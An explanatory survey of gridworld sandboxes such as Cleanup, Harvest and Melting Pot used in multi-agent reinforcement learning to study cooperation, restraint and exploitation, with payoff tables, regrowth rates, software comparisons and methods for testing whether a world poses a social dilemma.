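# Sandbox worlds for observing emergent moral behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning

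## What these worlds are for

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several agents in a shared environment learn at once, by trial and error, to increase their own rewards. Some researchers build small simulated worlds, much like simple video games, where actions that benefit an individual harm the group. They then record whether learning agents placed in these worlds come to hold back, contribute, punish or exploit one another. Social scientists had studied the same conflicts for decades, using mathematical games and human volunteers.

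### An orchard and a dirty river

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used a world called Cleanup to study how cooperation can arise among learners. Five players share a small map with an orchard and a river in separate parts. Each apple a player picks is worth one point. Waste collects in the river, and the dirtier the water, the more slowly apples grow. At the start the river is so dirty that no apples grow, so somebody has to clean it. Cleaning earns no points, and while one player cleans, the others can wait in the orchard and pick whatever apples appear.

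Each player is an agent, a program that repeatedly receives an observation and picks an action. In Cleanup, an agent observes a 15-by-15 window centered on itself, so an agent among the apples may not see who, if anyone, is at the river. It can step, turn or fire beams, one of which clears waste. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that is 1 for an apple and usually 0 otherwise. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. An episode is one run of the game from its starting state to the next reset, and an agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode.

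A new agent acts more or less at random. Learning changes its policy in light of the rewards that follow. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(o, a) of the long-run reward an agent can expect if it takes action a on seeing observation o. After each step the algorithm corrects that estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and α sets how much of it to close. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set it at 0.99 by default, which makes an apple 100 steps away worth about 0.37 of an apple now. The agent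 mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one in case it turns out to be better.

Hughes and colleagues used a different algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly. Under either algorithm, agents have difficulty learning to clean because the benefit arrives late and goes mostly to other agents.

Both groups of researchers used independent learning. Each agent has its own policy, learns from its own experience, and treats the other agents as part of the environment, without reasoning about what they are learning. This keeps training manageable, but each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. A habit that earned reward against their early policies may stop earning it once those policies change.

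### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to gridworlds

The older way to study such conflicts is the matrix game, in which each player makes one choice and a table gives the payoffs. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

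Game theorists call silence cooperation and confession defection, and they name the four payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. T is the temptation, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the "sucker" payoff of that cooperator. Leibo and colleagues give these numbers, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
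|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 4 (T) and cooperating yields 3 (R). If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 (P) and cooperating yields 0 (S). Defecting yields more either way, so two players who both reason like this get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The general pattern is T > R > P > S.

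The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of several social dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues count a matrix game as a social dilemma when mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S), and when players have at least one motive to defect. That motive can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S), both defined by payoffs rather than feelings. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. Chicken (R = 3, T = 4, S = 1, P = 0) has only greed, since a player facing a defector does better by cooperating. Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) has only fear, since nobody gains by betraying a cooperator and the only reason to defect is the worry that the other player will.

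Repetition makes these games richer because players can respond to earlier defections. But each choice is still a button press, while cooperation outside the laboratory usually takes time and comes in degrees. People start to cooperate or defect while watching what others are starting to do, and they often see only part of what is going on. Cooperation also takes skill. To contribute in Cleanup, an agent has to learn where the river is, how to aim the cleaning beam, and when to go.

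Leibo and colleagues used two gridworlds, simulated worlds of square cells in which agents move and act in discrete steps, to show that skill affects cooperation in ways a payoff table cannot capture. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can use a beam to knock each other out of the game temporarily. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are near it when it is caught. The researchers estimated payoff tables from the play of trained agents and found Prisoner's Dilemmas in both games. When they gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering but fell in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, so extra capacity helps agents learn the harder behavior in each game.

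Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, point out that most laboratory studies of shared resources asked human participants only to decide how much to take. Later experimenters had people steer figures around a screen in real time, and participants often solved the problem of sharing the resource by dividing it into territories. A large part of the case for using learning agents was that they could generate predictions for these games, which were too complicated for standard game theory.

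### Providing and refraining

Dilemmas with many players fall into two broad types. In a public goods dilemma, such as Cleanup, each agent gains by leaving others to provide something that benefits everyone. In a commons dilemma, each agent gains by overusing a shared resource. The usual example is Harvest, an orchard where apples regrow only near other apples, so a group that strips a patch bare gets nothing more from it for the rest of the episode.

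The difference matters when reading results, because an idle agent is showing perfect restraint in Harvest but free riding in Cleanup. In a commons, incompetence can therefore be mistaken for virtue. The untrained agents of Perolat and colleagues left their orchard full of apples and collected nearly as much as the group ever would, but they did so by wandering at random, not through prudence.

### What "moral" and "emergent" mean here

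In this kind of work, moral behavior means conduct that helps or harms others. Conduct is prosocial when it benefits others but leaves the agent worse off, and exploitative when it benefits the agent but leaves others worse off. The Prisoner's Dilemma has long linked such conduct to philosophical ethics. Both players prefer the outcome of two altruistic moves to that of two selfish ones, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, led David Gauthier and others to think the game important for understanding what morality is.

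None of this shows why an agent behaves well. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues that when agents' policies depend only on the rewards they earn, their decisions reflect no moral considerations at all. That seems right for an agent in Cleanup that cleans the river because cleaning has tended to bring it apples. The agent's motive makes no difference to how clean the river is, but it matters for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that cleans only for the reward can be expected to stop when cleaning is no longer rewarding, so knowing how often it cleaned is not enough. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) addresses this by testing whether an agent still behaves well when doing so means giving up more reward.

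The 2024 paper also argues that moral gridworlds are too simple. In one of its examples, an agent must fetch milk without stepping on babies, and no philosopher disputes the right answer. This criticism is weaker against social dilemmas, because decent people disagree about how long to keep cleaning for people who never help, or how harshly to fine them.

"Emergent" conduct is conduct that nobody scripted or rewarded directly. In one experiment by Perolat and colleagues, only one agent out of twelve could fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gained or lost any reward from the beam itself. The agent with the beam learned to hold a small territory, drive the others out and harvest sustainably inside, and it earned more reward than they did. The designers had supplied the apples and the beam, but the agent discovered how to defend a territory on its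 own. It is debatable whether this was good conduct, since the same policy preserved the trees and shut out eleven other agents. The term "emergent" applies more loosely once a designer adds an intrinsic reward, such as a penalty for unequal outcomes. Cleaning may still emerge from such a penalty, but the designer has influenced the result.

### Explaining cooperation and evaluating agents

Researchers use these worlds for two purposes that are easy to confuse. The descriptive aim is to explain how cooperation arises, or fails to, among learners. Leibo and colleagues ask, "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" For this purpose, a group that ruins its orchard is a valid result. The descriptive aim also explains why the agents start out selfish. Researchers could reward every agent for the whole group's harvest, but Hughes and colleagues object that this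 assumes away what they want to study, altruism arising in individuals. They hope to learn which individual tendencies make human groups cooperate. Such agents are very different from people, and Leibo and colleagues say that their model addresses only the part of cooperation that arises by habit and leaves out conscious deliberation.

The evaluative aim is to find out whether a particular set of agents is fit to be deployed among others, so a ruined orchard counts against the agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, imagine a maker of self-driving cars that cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars must cope with drivers they never met in training and must also pass the test of "what if everyone behaved like that?" Agents that have only played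 with each other can do very well together and badly with anyone else, so Melting Pot, a collection of test worlds, puts trained agents among unfamiliar ones.

Recent evaluative work often uses pretrained agents, which run on large language models trained on vast amounts of text before they enter the world. Software called a harness presents the world to the model as text, stores the model's notes and carries out the actions it chooses. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put eight such models, among them GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, into versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, in teams of five copies of the same model. Each team played the same map five times, and the models could carry lessons from one trial to the next. Working out the rules often raised their scores but did not reliably sustain cooperation. In the Cleanup version, fewer and fewer agents did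 the cleaning, and in the Harvest version, every team eventually exhausted the apples. The researchers ran only three sampled configurations per model in each world, so the ranking of the models deserves less weight than their shared failure to sustain cooperation reliably.

When an agent learns from scratch, its behavior comes from the world, the rewards and the learning algorithm, all of which the researcher chose. A pretrained agent also brings habits from its earlier training, and its training data very likely included discussions of the tragedy of the commons. Its restraint in an orchard might show a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, partners and descriptions. It might equally be a response to the wording of the prompt or to a game the agent recognizes. The agent's failure might result from poor navigation and show nothing about its dispositions.

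### The steps of an experiment

An experiment that could bear on these questions runs roughly as follows. Few studies take every step.

1. Choose a world with the right conflict in it. To study restraint, use a commons; to study contribution, a public good.
2. Check that the conflict is real, by comparing what an agent earns from cooperating and from defecting as the number of other cooperators changes. A world can look like a dilemma and not be one.
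3. Decide what to measure. Total return is not enough, because a group can have a large harvest while one member takes nearly all of it.
4. Train self-interested agents, several times over from different random starting points, to see what happens without help.
5. Change the agents' motives or their means of sanctioning each other, and train again. The comparison with step 4 carries the result.
6. Put the trained agents among strangers, including some who exploit them.
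7. Probe the reasons for good conduct by varying what it costs the agent and what it brings in return.

With a pretrained agent, the harness replaces training from scratch in step 4, though some researchers also train the model inside the world. Researchers using a pretrained agent need to describe the same world in different words and see whether the agent behaves the same way. They also need to confirm that it can find the river and clean it before drawing conclusions from its failure to do so.

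## Choosing a world

The rules of a world limit what an experiment in it can find. Agents cannot overharvest apples that always grow back, and they cannot punish a free rider unless they have a way to hurt one. Anyone rebuilding these worlds will also find that versions with the same name use different parameter values, and that the papers state a few rules backwards.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

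In both games by Leibo and colleagues, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and an agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. At each step it can move one square in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam, or stand still.

In Gathering, an apple is worth 1 and reappears a fixed number of steps after a player eats it. Players can fire a beam in a straight line, and a second hit removes the rival from the game for a fixed time. Hits carry no reward for either player, so the only reason to fire is to get the apples without competition while the rival is gone. The researchers varied both delays. Longer waits for apples make food scarcer, and longer removals make a successful attack worth more.

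Researchers can use the game to study aggression, which Leibo and colleagues measured as the rate of firing while both players were in play. It is no use for studying restraint, because apples return on schedule however many the players eat. Peace is also hard to interpret when food is plentiful, because if apples return faster than one player can pick them, that player loses nothing to a rival and has no temptation to attack.

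In Wolfpack, when either of the two wolves touches the prey, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward. The reward is larger if both are there, on the idea that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers better than one. The designers can adjust the radius and the size of the bonus. To cooperate, a wolf either finds the other before hunting or finds the prey and waits. Neither is much of a sacrifice, because a wolf that hunts alone also gives up the team reward, so Wolfpack is better for studying coordination than generosity.

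### Harvest

Perolat and colleagues introduced the orchard, and Hughes and colleagues used a version called Harvest. Each apple is worth 1, and apples grow only in certain cells. At each step, each of these cells that is empty regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples are within distance 2.

Later versions keep this rule but make apples regrow more slowly. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), an enlarged release of the Melting Pot collection, introduced the slower rates. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation of nine such worlds, kept them.

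| Apples within distance 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Hughes and colleagues | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agapiou and colleagues; Guo and colleagues | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Hughes and colleagues measure distance in horizontal and vertical steps, while Agapiou and colleagues use straight-line distance. On a square grid, both definitions give the same 12 neighboring cells, so a builder can use either.

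The layout matters as well as the rates. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues arranged the apples in regions that depend on each other to varying degrees, some through only a few linking apples. To keep the orchard alive, a group has to pick from the dense parts and spare the links. Restraint therefore requires knowing which apples to leave, and an agent that eats the wrong one may be ignorant rather than greedy.

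### A patch of four apples

The smallest useful example is a two-by-two patch with no other apples nearby. Each cell lies within distance 2 of the other three. If a single agent eats one apple and leaves three, the empty cell refills with probability 0.05 per step under the rates of Hughes and colleagues, which takes 20 steps on average. An agent that eats each new apple as it appears gets about 50 in an episode of 1,000 steps. If it strips the patch instead, it gets four apples and then nothing, because a cell with no neighboring apples never refills.

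Partial restraint falls in between. With two apples left standing, two empty cells each refill with probability 0.02, yielding 0.04 new apples per step, or 40 in an episode. With one left standing, three cells each refill with probability 0.005, and the yield drops to 15. Under the older rates of Perolat and colleagues, an empty cell is as likely to refill with one neighboring apple as with two, so leaving one apple yields 30 and leaving two yields only 20. Leaving three still yields the most, at 50.

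However, a learning agent discounts later apples. With a discount factor γ, a steady supply of p apples per step is worth about p/(1 − γ) apples now, which is 100p when γ is 0.99. Under the rates of Hughes and colleagues, leaving three apples uneaten is then worth about 5 apples, against 3 for eating them at once. Restraint is still better, but the ratio is much smaller than 50 to 4.

Under the slower rates of Melting Pot 2.0, the same income is worth only 2.5. Agapiou and colleagues trained their agents with γ at 0.99, and an agent with that discount factor does better to strip this patch even if it has the patch to itself. Their remark that a lone agent has no incentive to take a patch's last apple, except near the end of an episode, is true of the total harvest but not of the discounted harvest from a patch this small. The problem is less severe in larger patches, where many cells can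 refill at once. Still, agents might ruin an orchard because they discount future apples, rather than because their interests conflict. Training one agent alone can test this. When Perolat and colleagues did so on a small map, the agent learned to harvest sustainably.

A second agent may also reach the patch. Under the same rates from Hughes and colleagues, the two share about 50 apples, or 25 each, if both hold back. If one takes a single apple and leaves the rest while the other strips the patch, they get 1 and 3. If both strip it, they get about 2 each. In the payoff tables' notation, R = 25, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. The patch is therefore a Stag Hunt, and an agent's only motive for stripping it is fear that the other will.

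Even a small fear of rivals is enough to make an agent eat the apples it would otherwise spare. Suppose that at each step a rival arrives with probability q and eats everything left. An agent that leaves three apples standing collects 0.05 apples per step until then, or 0.05/q in expectation, while eating the three immediately yields 3. Restraint is better only if q is below 1/60, meaning that rivals arrive more than 60 steps apart on average. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 150 steps. Rivals can easily come more often than that on a map with several roaming agents, and then an agent that spares its apples is mostly feeding others. Greed is also a motive on a full map, because an agent that has stripped one patch can walk to the next.

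### Cleanup

In Hughes and colleagues' version of Cleanup, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples stop growing at that level, and every episode starts there. Once the river is below that level, the group has to clear one cell of waste every two steps on average, or about 500 in 1,000 steps, to keep it from getting dirtier. Cleaning is a separate action done in a separate place, so a researcher can count exactly how much each agent contributes. Agents can free ride, take turns, or divide the labor so that some clean and others pick apples.

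Apple growth should be fastest when the river is clean and fall linearly to zero when waste covers 40% of it. Hughes and colleagues describe it that way in their main text, but their appendix gives the probability of an apple as 0.125x, where x is how saturated the river is with waste. Read literally, this means apples grow fastest when the river is dirtiest, so agents would have no reason to clean it. Agapiou and colleagues make a similar slip in their wording when they call the growth rate "inversely related to the cleanliness" of the river.

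Guo and colleagues print a more general formula for the probability P of regrowth, in which d is the polluted fraction of the river:

P = α · min( max( (d − θ_d) / (θ_r − θ_d), 0 ), 1 )

Here α is the maximum growth rate, θ_d is the depletion threshold and θ_r is the restoration threshold. Setting θ_d to 0.4 and θ_r to 0 gives the right behavior, since P then falls from α in a clean river to 0 at 40% pollution. But the paper defines the depletion threshold as the lower of the two, which would make growth rise with pollution.

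Its account of the opening is also puzzling. It describes a river that stays uncontaminated for the first 50 steps, which would let even pure free riders eat for a while. Yet the self-interested agents that Guo and colleagues trained in Clean Up earned nothing. Probably the river starts dirty and the 50 steps are only a delay before new waste appears.

Anyone rebuilding the game should read working code before trusting these formulas. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) links to an open-source version of Cleanup and Harvest. They can also test their own version by running an episode in which nobody cleans, where no apples should grow. If they then clear the river by hand, apples should grow at the maximum rate.

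### Time-outs and fines

Most of these worlds give agents a way to hurt one another, and the form of harm affects how their behavior can be interpreted. In Perolat and colleagues' world, a hit removes an agent for 25 steps. Hughes and colleagues replaced removal with a fine in both Harvest and Cleanup. A hit takes 50 reward from the agent struck and 1 from the agent that fired, and a miss carries no penalty. The Melting Pot version of Clean Up uses removal again, for 50 steps.

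A time-out can benefit the agent that fires, because it removes a competitor for the apples. The same shot might be punishment for overharvesting, defense of a territory or robbery, and counting shots does not distinguish these motives. Time-outs also leave fewer agents eating at any moment, so the apples last longer. Perolat and colleagues found that this alone could keep an orchard alive, so a healthy orchard in such a world is not necessarily evidence of restraint.

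A fined agent stays where it is and can keep eating. The agent that imposed the fine loses a point and can recover it only if the target later behaves differently, which may also benefit everyone else. Fines are therefore better suited than time-outs to studying costly punishment. They also resemble the experiments with human participants, who could pay a fee to reduce someone else's score. Perolat and colleagues prefer the time-out as the more realistic mechanism because it has an effect within the game and not just on the scores.

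The two penalties differ enormously in size. A fine of 50 equals the entire yield of the four-apple patch over an episode, while an agent living off that patch loses about 1.25 apples during a 25-step time-out. Fines also reduce the group's total return, so a group can keep its orchard in excellent condition and still score poorly.

Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-growing world in Melting Pot 2.0, has a graduated penalty. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark on it. A second hit within 50 steps removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. Agents in this world could in principle learn to warn before they punish, which neither a flat fine nor a simple time-out allows.

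### Walls, space and sight

A map's walls determine whether agents can solve a commons dilemma by keeping each other out. Perolat and colleagues built three maps with apples in the same places. Each region has one entrance in the first map and three in the second, while the third map has no interior walls. Any difference in behavior between the maps therefore comes from how easily an agent can defend a region. Making regions easier to defend led to more unequal harvests.

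Agapiou and colleagues offer a similar choice. Commons Harvest: Open has no rooms to defend. In Commons Harvest: Closed, the apples are in rooms that one agent can guard. An agent that keeps everyone else out of a room is in the same position as the lone agent on its patch, so sparing apples is simply good management. High sustainability in this version may show that agents can hold private property while those outside go without. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, each room has two entrances and needs two guards, who must trust each other to hold their doors and not overeat. This version can reveal partners cooperating at everyone else's expense. The Open version is the best starting point for a researcher interested in restraint toward the whole group.

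The size of the map determines the pressure on the resource. On the smallest map used by Perolat and colleagues, a single agent acting at random sometimes eats every apple. They designed their large open map so that one agent cannot exhaust the apples but several harvesting together easily can, as a test of collective restraint requires. If the map is too big for its population, no agent's harvesting harms the others, so there is no dilemma.

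What agents can see limits how they can treat one another. In most Melting Pot worlds, an agent sees nine rows ahead, one behind and five columns to either side, so a rival can approach from behind without warning. In the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, each agent sees itself in blue and every other agent in red, so it can't tell by sight whether a neighbor stripped the last patch or spared it. Agents can react to what another is doing in front of them, but they have almost no basis for a lasting grudge or gratitude toward a particular individual.

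Allelopathic Harvest makes players' past conduct visible. A player takes on the color of the berries it last planted, and it may turn white when it eats, so others can tell who has contributed lately and decide whom to punish. Hughes and colleagues went further in their experiments on fairness by letting every agent observe a running record of all players' recent rewards. These agents can respond to inequality between players they cannot see, which few animals or people could do in the same position.

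### Worlds for other kinds of conduct

Gathering, Harvest and Cleanup cover aggression, restraint and contribution. For other conduct there are other worlds, nearly all of them in Melting Pot 2.0.

Coins tests whether an agent will harm another for a small gain. Two players share a room where coins appear, each equally likely to be either player's color. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. If both players take every coin they can reach, they each end up with about zero, because about half the coins each one takes are the other's color. The harm is immediate and easy to calculate, so an agent is less likely than in Harvest to do damage through shortsightedness.

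Territory is about respecting borders. Players claim walls by painting them, and once the paint has dried for 25 steps, each wall gives its owner reward at a rate of 0.01 per step. Players can also fire at walls and at each other. Two hits permanently destroy a wall, and two hits on a player remove it for the rest of the episode and make all its walls unclaimed again. In the Rooms version, each player starts in its own room. Staying there is easy, so an invasion is hard to attribute to a failure to learn better behavior.

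Externality Mushrooms offers four kinds of food, three of which differ in who benefits. In a game with five players, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five players (0.4 each), and a blue one gives 3, split equally among the four players who didn't eat it (0.75 each). Eating green or blue also freezes the eater for several steps of digestion. These rewards arrive immediately, which makes it much easier to connect an act with its effects. Eating blue can also benefit the eater later, because it can make green and red mushrooms regrow as well as blue ones. The orange kind is mainly a means of harm. In Melting Pot, eating one reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and destroys each red mushroom with probability 0.25.

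Gift Refinements is a test of trust that Agapiou and colleagues modeled on a game from behavioral economics. Players collect tokens worth one point each. When a player gives away a collected token, the recipient gets three, and giving away one of those turns it into three again. Two players who pass tokens back and forth can therefore turn one point into nine, but the recipient doesn't have to return anything.

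In Coop Mining, a player can mine iron alone for a reward of 1 or try for gold, which gives 8 to each of two players who strike it within three steps of each other. A player who tries for gold without a partner earns nothing. As in a Stag Hunt, the obstacle to cooperation is doubt that the other player will join in, so an agent that mines only iron may be cautious rather than selfish.

In Allelopathic Harvest, players benefit from contributing to shared work and compromising on its goal. Sixteen players share 348 berry plants, a third each of red, green and blue. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of plants of its color on the map. That probability is 0.00058 with an even split and three times as high, 0.00174, if all the plants are the same color. Replanting takes time that a player could spend eating, so players are tempted to leave it to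 others. They also disagree about which color to plant, because half get 2 points for red berries and 1 for the rest, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for the rest. Even players who don't get their preferred color gain from settling on one, since three times as many berries at 1 point each are worth more than the original mixture. Researchers can therefore use this world to observe whether agents accept a convention that favors others.

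Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena turns the matrix game into one played on a map. Players gather tokens that stand for cooperation or defection, and when one hits another with a beam, both receive rewards based on the tokens they carry. A player with three cooperation tokens and one defection token counts as three-quarters cooperative. In the Melting Pot version, players cannot see each other's tokens, but they can watch what others collect and choose whom to approach. This makes the Arena useful for studying partner choice, which the two-player matrix game leaves out.

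### Software

Researchers have three main open-source options. The 2019 code that Jaques and colleagues link to contains only Cleanup and Harvest, and is the natural choice for comparing with early results in those two games. Melting Pot 2.0 has more than 50 worlds and over 250 tests with unfamiliar partners. SocialJax, published at ICLR 2026, has nine worlds: Coins, the three versions of Commons Harvest, Clean Up, Coop Mining, Mushrooms, Gift Refinement and Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena. It lacks Territory and Allelopathic Harvest. A later suite, OpenSocialJax, is for experiments with language models.

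The main reason to choose SocialJax is its speed. Agapiou and colleagues trained each of their agents for a billion steps. Guo and colleagues report that a billion steps of Coins take up to 3 hours in SocialJax. On Melting Pot, they take about 150 hours with RLlib and 1,300 with Stable-Baselines3, both common training libraries. For Clean Up, SocialJax is 50 to 140 times as fast as Melting Pot. An experiment with five training runs of Coins in each of two conditions would take a little over a day in SocialJax and about two months on Melting Pot with RLlib. This difference can determine whether a small laboratory repeats its runs often enough to trust the results.

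The speed comes from running thousands of copies of a world at once on a graphics processor. In Clean Up, a single copy runs at about 1,100 steps per second, slower than the original's 2,700, but 4,096 copies together reach about 610,000. Guo and colleagues made the comparison on a machine with one powerful graphics processor and 14 CPU cores, which favors their design. A laboratory with hundreds of cores would see a smaller gain.

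SocialJax also offers faster training in which all agents share one neural network. According to the paper, separate networks are slower but keep agents from converging on uniform conventions. A researcher who wants to know whether some agents become cleaners and others free riders should probably use separate networks.

Melting Pot and SocialJax differ even in environments that share a name. Melting Pot agents see colored pixels, while SocialJax agents receive a grid of numbers that identify the objects around them. Gold in Coop Mining requires exactly two miners in Melting Pot, but SocialJax allows two to four. In SocialJax, eating an orange mushroom takes 0.2 from every player's reward and does not affect the red mushrooms. Red mushrooms take 10 steps to digest in SocialJax but are digested instantly in Melting Pot. Because the selfish choice of eating a red mushroom also takes time in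 SocialJax, agents that eat fewer of them there than in Melting Pot are not necessarily more generous.

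## Checking for a dilemma and measuring conduct

A world's reward rules suggest whether it poses a social dilemma, but an agent's gain from helping or holding back also depends on how fast apples regrow, how other agents respond and how well everyone plays. Researchers therefore have agents play the game, estimate the payoffs from the results and check whether they meet the conditions for a social dilemma. They also need to measure the agents' behavior, because an agent's return does not show how it got its apples.

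### Two players

Leibo and colleagues classify whole policies as cooperating or defecting, because no single step in a gridworld amounts to cooperation. They then pair policies from the two sets in every combination. R is the expected discounted return to each player when two cooperators meet, and P is the return to each when two defectors meet. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator's return is S and the defector's is T. These four numbers make up the empirical payoff matrix. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, they satisfy the inequalities for matrix game social dilemmas: R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear).

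For Gathering, the researchers trained some agents where apples were plentiful and time-outs short, and others where apples were scarce and time-outs long. Agents from the plentiful worlds seldom fired and served as cooperators, while the more aggressive agents from the scarce worlds served as defectors. The researchers drew policies from the two sets, had them play an episode, and entered the rewards in the matching cell of the payoff matrix. They repeated this until the average rewards settled.

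Some settings did not produce a dilemma, and Wolfpack produced a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt depending on the capture radius and the team bonus. Anyone who changes a world's parameters therefore has to check again whether it poses a dilemma.

### Any number of players

With more players, a payoff table needs a cell for every combination of choices. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is simpler and works when the players are interchangeable, so that only the number of cooperators matters. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other players cooperate. One curve shows what a player earns by cooperating, and the other shows what it earns by defecting. The gap between the curves at any point is what that player would gain or lose by switching if no one else did.

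Hughes and colleagues base their definition for N players on this diagram. They write R_c(k) and R_d(k) for the average returns of cooperators and defectors in a group with k cooperators. A world is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

1. R_c(N) > R_d(0). Everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting.
2. R_c(N) > R_c(0). Everyone cooperating is better than cooperating alone among defectors.
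3. Fear, greed or both. Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). The paper writes this as R_d(i) > R_c(i) for small or large i.

With no cooperators in the group, there are no returns to average for R_c(0), so it must mean the return of a cooperator with no cooperating partners. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the other players. If x of them cooperate, a player earns C(x) = R_c(x + 1) by cooperating and D(x) = R_d(x) by defecting. The first two conditions become C(N − 1) > D(0) and C(N − 1) > C(0). Fear and greed both mean that D(x) > C(x), fear at low x and greed at high x.

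### A five-player example

Suppose each of five players can give up 15 units of reward so that every player, itself included, gains 10. If x of the others cooperate, a player earns C(x) = 10(x + 1) − 15 = 10x − 5 by cooperating and D(x) = 10x by defecting.

| Others who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −5 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

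A player always earns 5 more by defecting, so both fear and greed are present. The only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, is for everyone to defect and earn 0. If everyone cooperated, each would earn 35.

Checking for a dilemma requires comparing two groups that differ in one player's choice. If the cost in the example is lowered from 15 to 8, a cooperator gets back more than it contributes. Cooperating then earns 2 more than defecting whatever the others do, so there is no dilemma. Yet in any mixed group the cooperators still earn 8 less than the defectors, because everyone receives the same benefit and only the cooperators bear the cost. A researcher who compared R_c(k) with R_d(k) in the same group would therefore wrongly find a dilemma.

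### Stricter and looser tests

The N-player definition has no counterpart to the condition 2R > T + S, so a world can qualify even if the group earns most when a few members defect. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) rule this out by requiring the group's total to rise whenever an agent switches to cooperating, whatever the others do. They also require that each agent gain by defecting in at least one situation and that all agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

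The five-player example passes, since each additional cooperator adds 35 to the total. The four-apple patch from the previous section fails, although it is a Stag Hunt by the two-player test. If one agent strips the patch, the pair gets four apples in total whether or not the other holds back, so one agent's restraint alone does not raise the total.

All these N-player tests are harder to apply when the players differ. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, half the players prefer red berries and half prefer green, and average payoffs could hide the fact that one group has no reason to cooperate. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires the two-player conditions to hold for each agent, using that agent's own payoffs. The equivalent in a larger group is to plot a separate pair of curves for each type of player.

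*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) counts a game as a dilemma if its "price of anarchy" exceeds 1, a test that doesn't require sorting policies into two kinds. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best total return the group could achieve to the total at a Nash equilibrium, usually the worst one. In the five-player example, the ratio has no finite value because the best total is 175 and the equilibrium total is 0. In a gridworld, researchers cannot calculate the equilibria exactly, so they have to use trained agents instead. If those agents have failed to learn a better policy, the ratio will exceed 1 even without a dilemma.

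### Where the cooperators and defectors come from

A Schelling diagram describes only the policies used to make it. Hughes and colleagues got their policies by altering the worlds. In Harvest, they prevented some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, which forced those agents to cooperate. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning.

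These changes produce two clearly different kinds of conduct, but they also partly determine the result. In Harvest, an agent that may pick any apple could copy a restrained agent if restraint earned more, so with enough training and the same companions it should earn at least as much. It would therefore be unsurprising if defectors earned more, and the more informative result is that the whole group does better under restraint. In Cleanup, the defectors have fewer options than the cleaners, so it is more informative if they earn more. But the group reward keeps the cleaners from being fully selfish, and a selfish agent free to clean might earn more than either kind by cleaning only when apples run out. The diagrams establish that two ways of behaving conflict, but they do not show that agents would learn either one without these changes.

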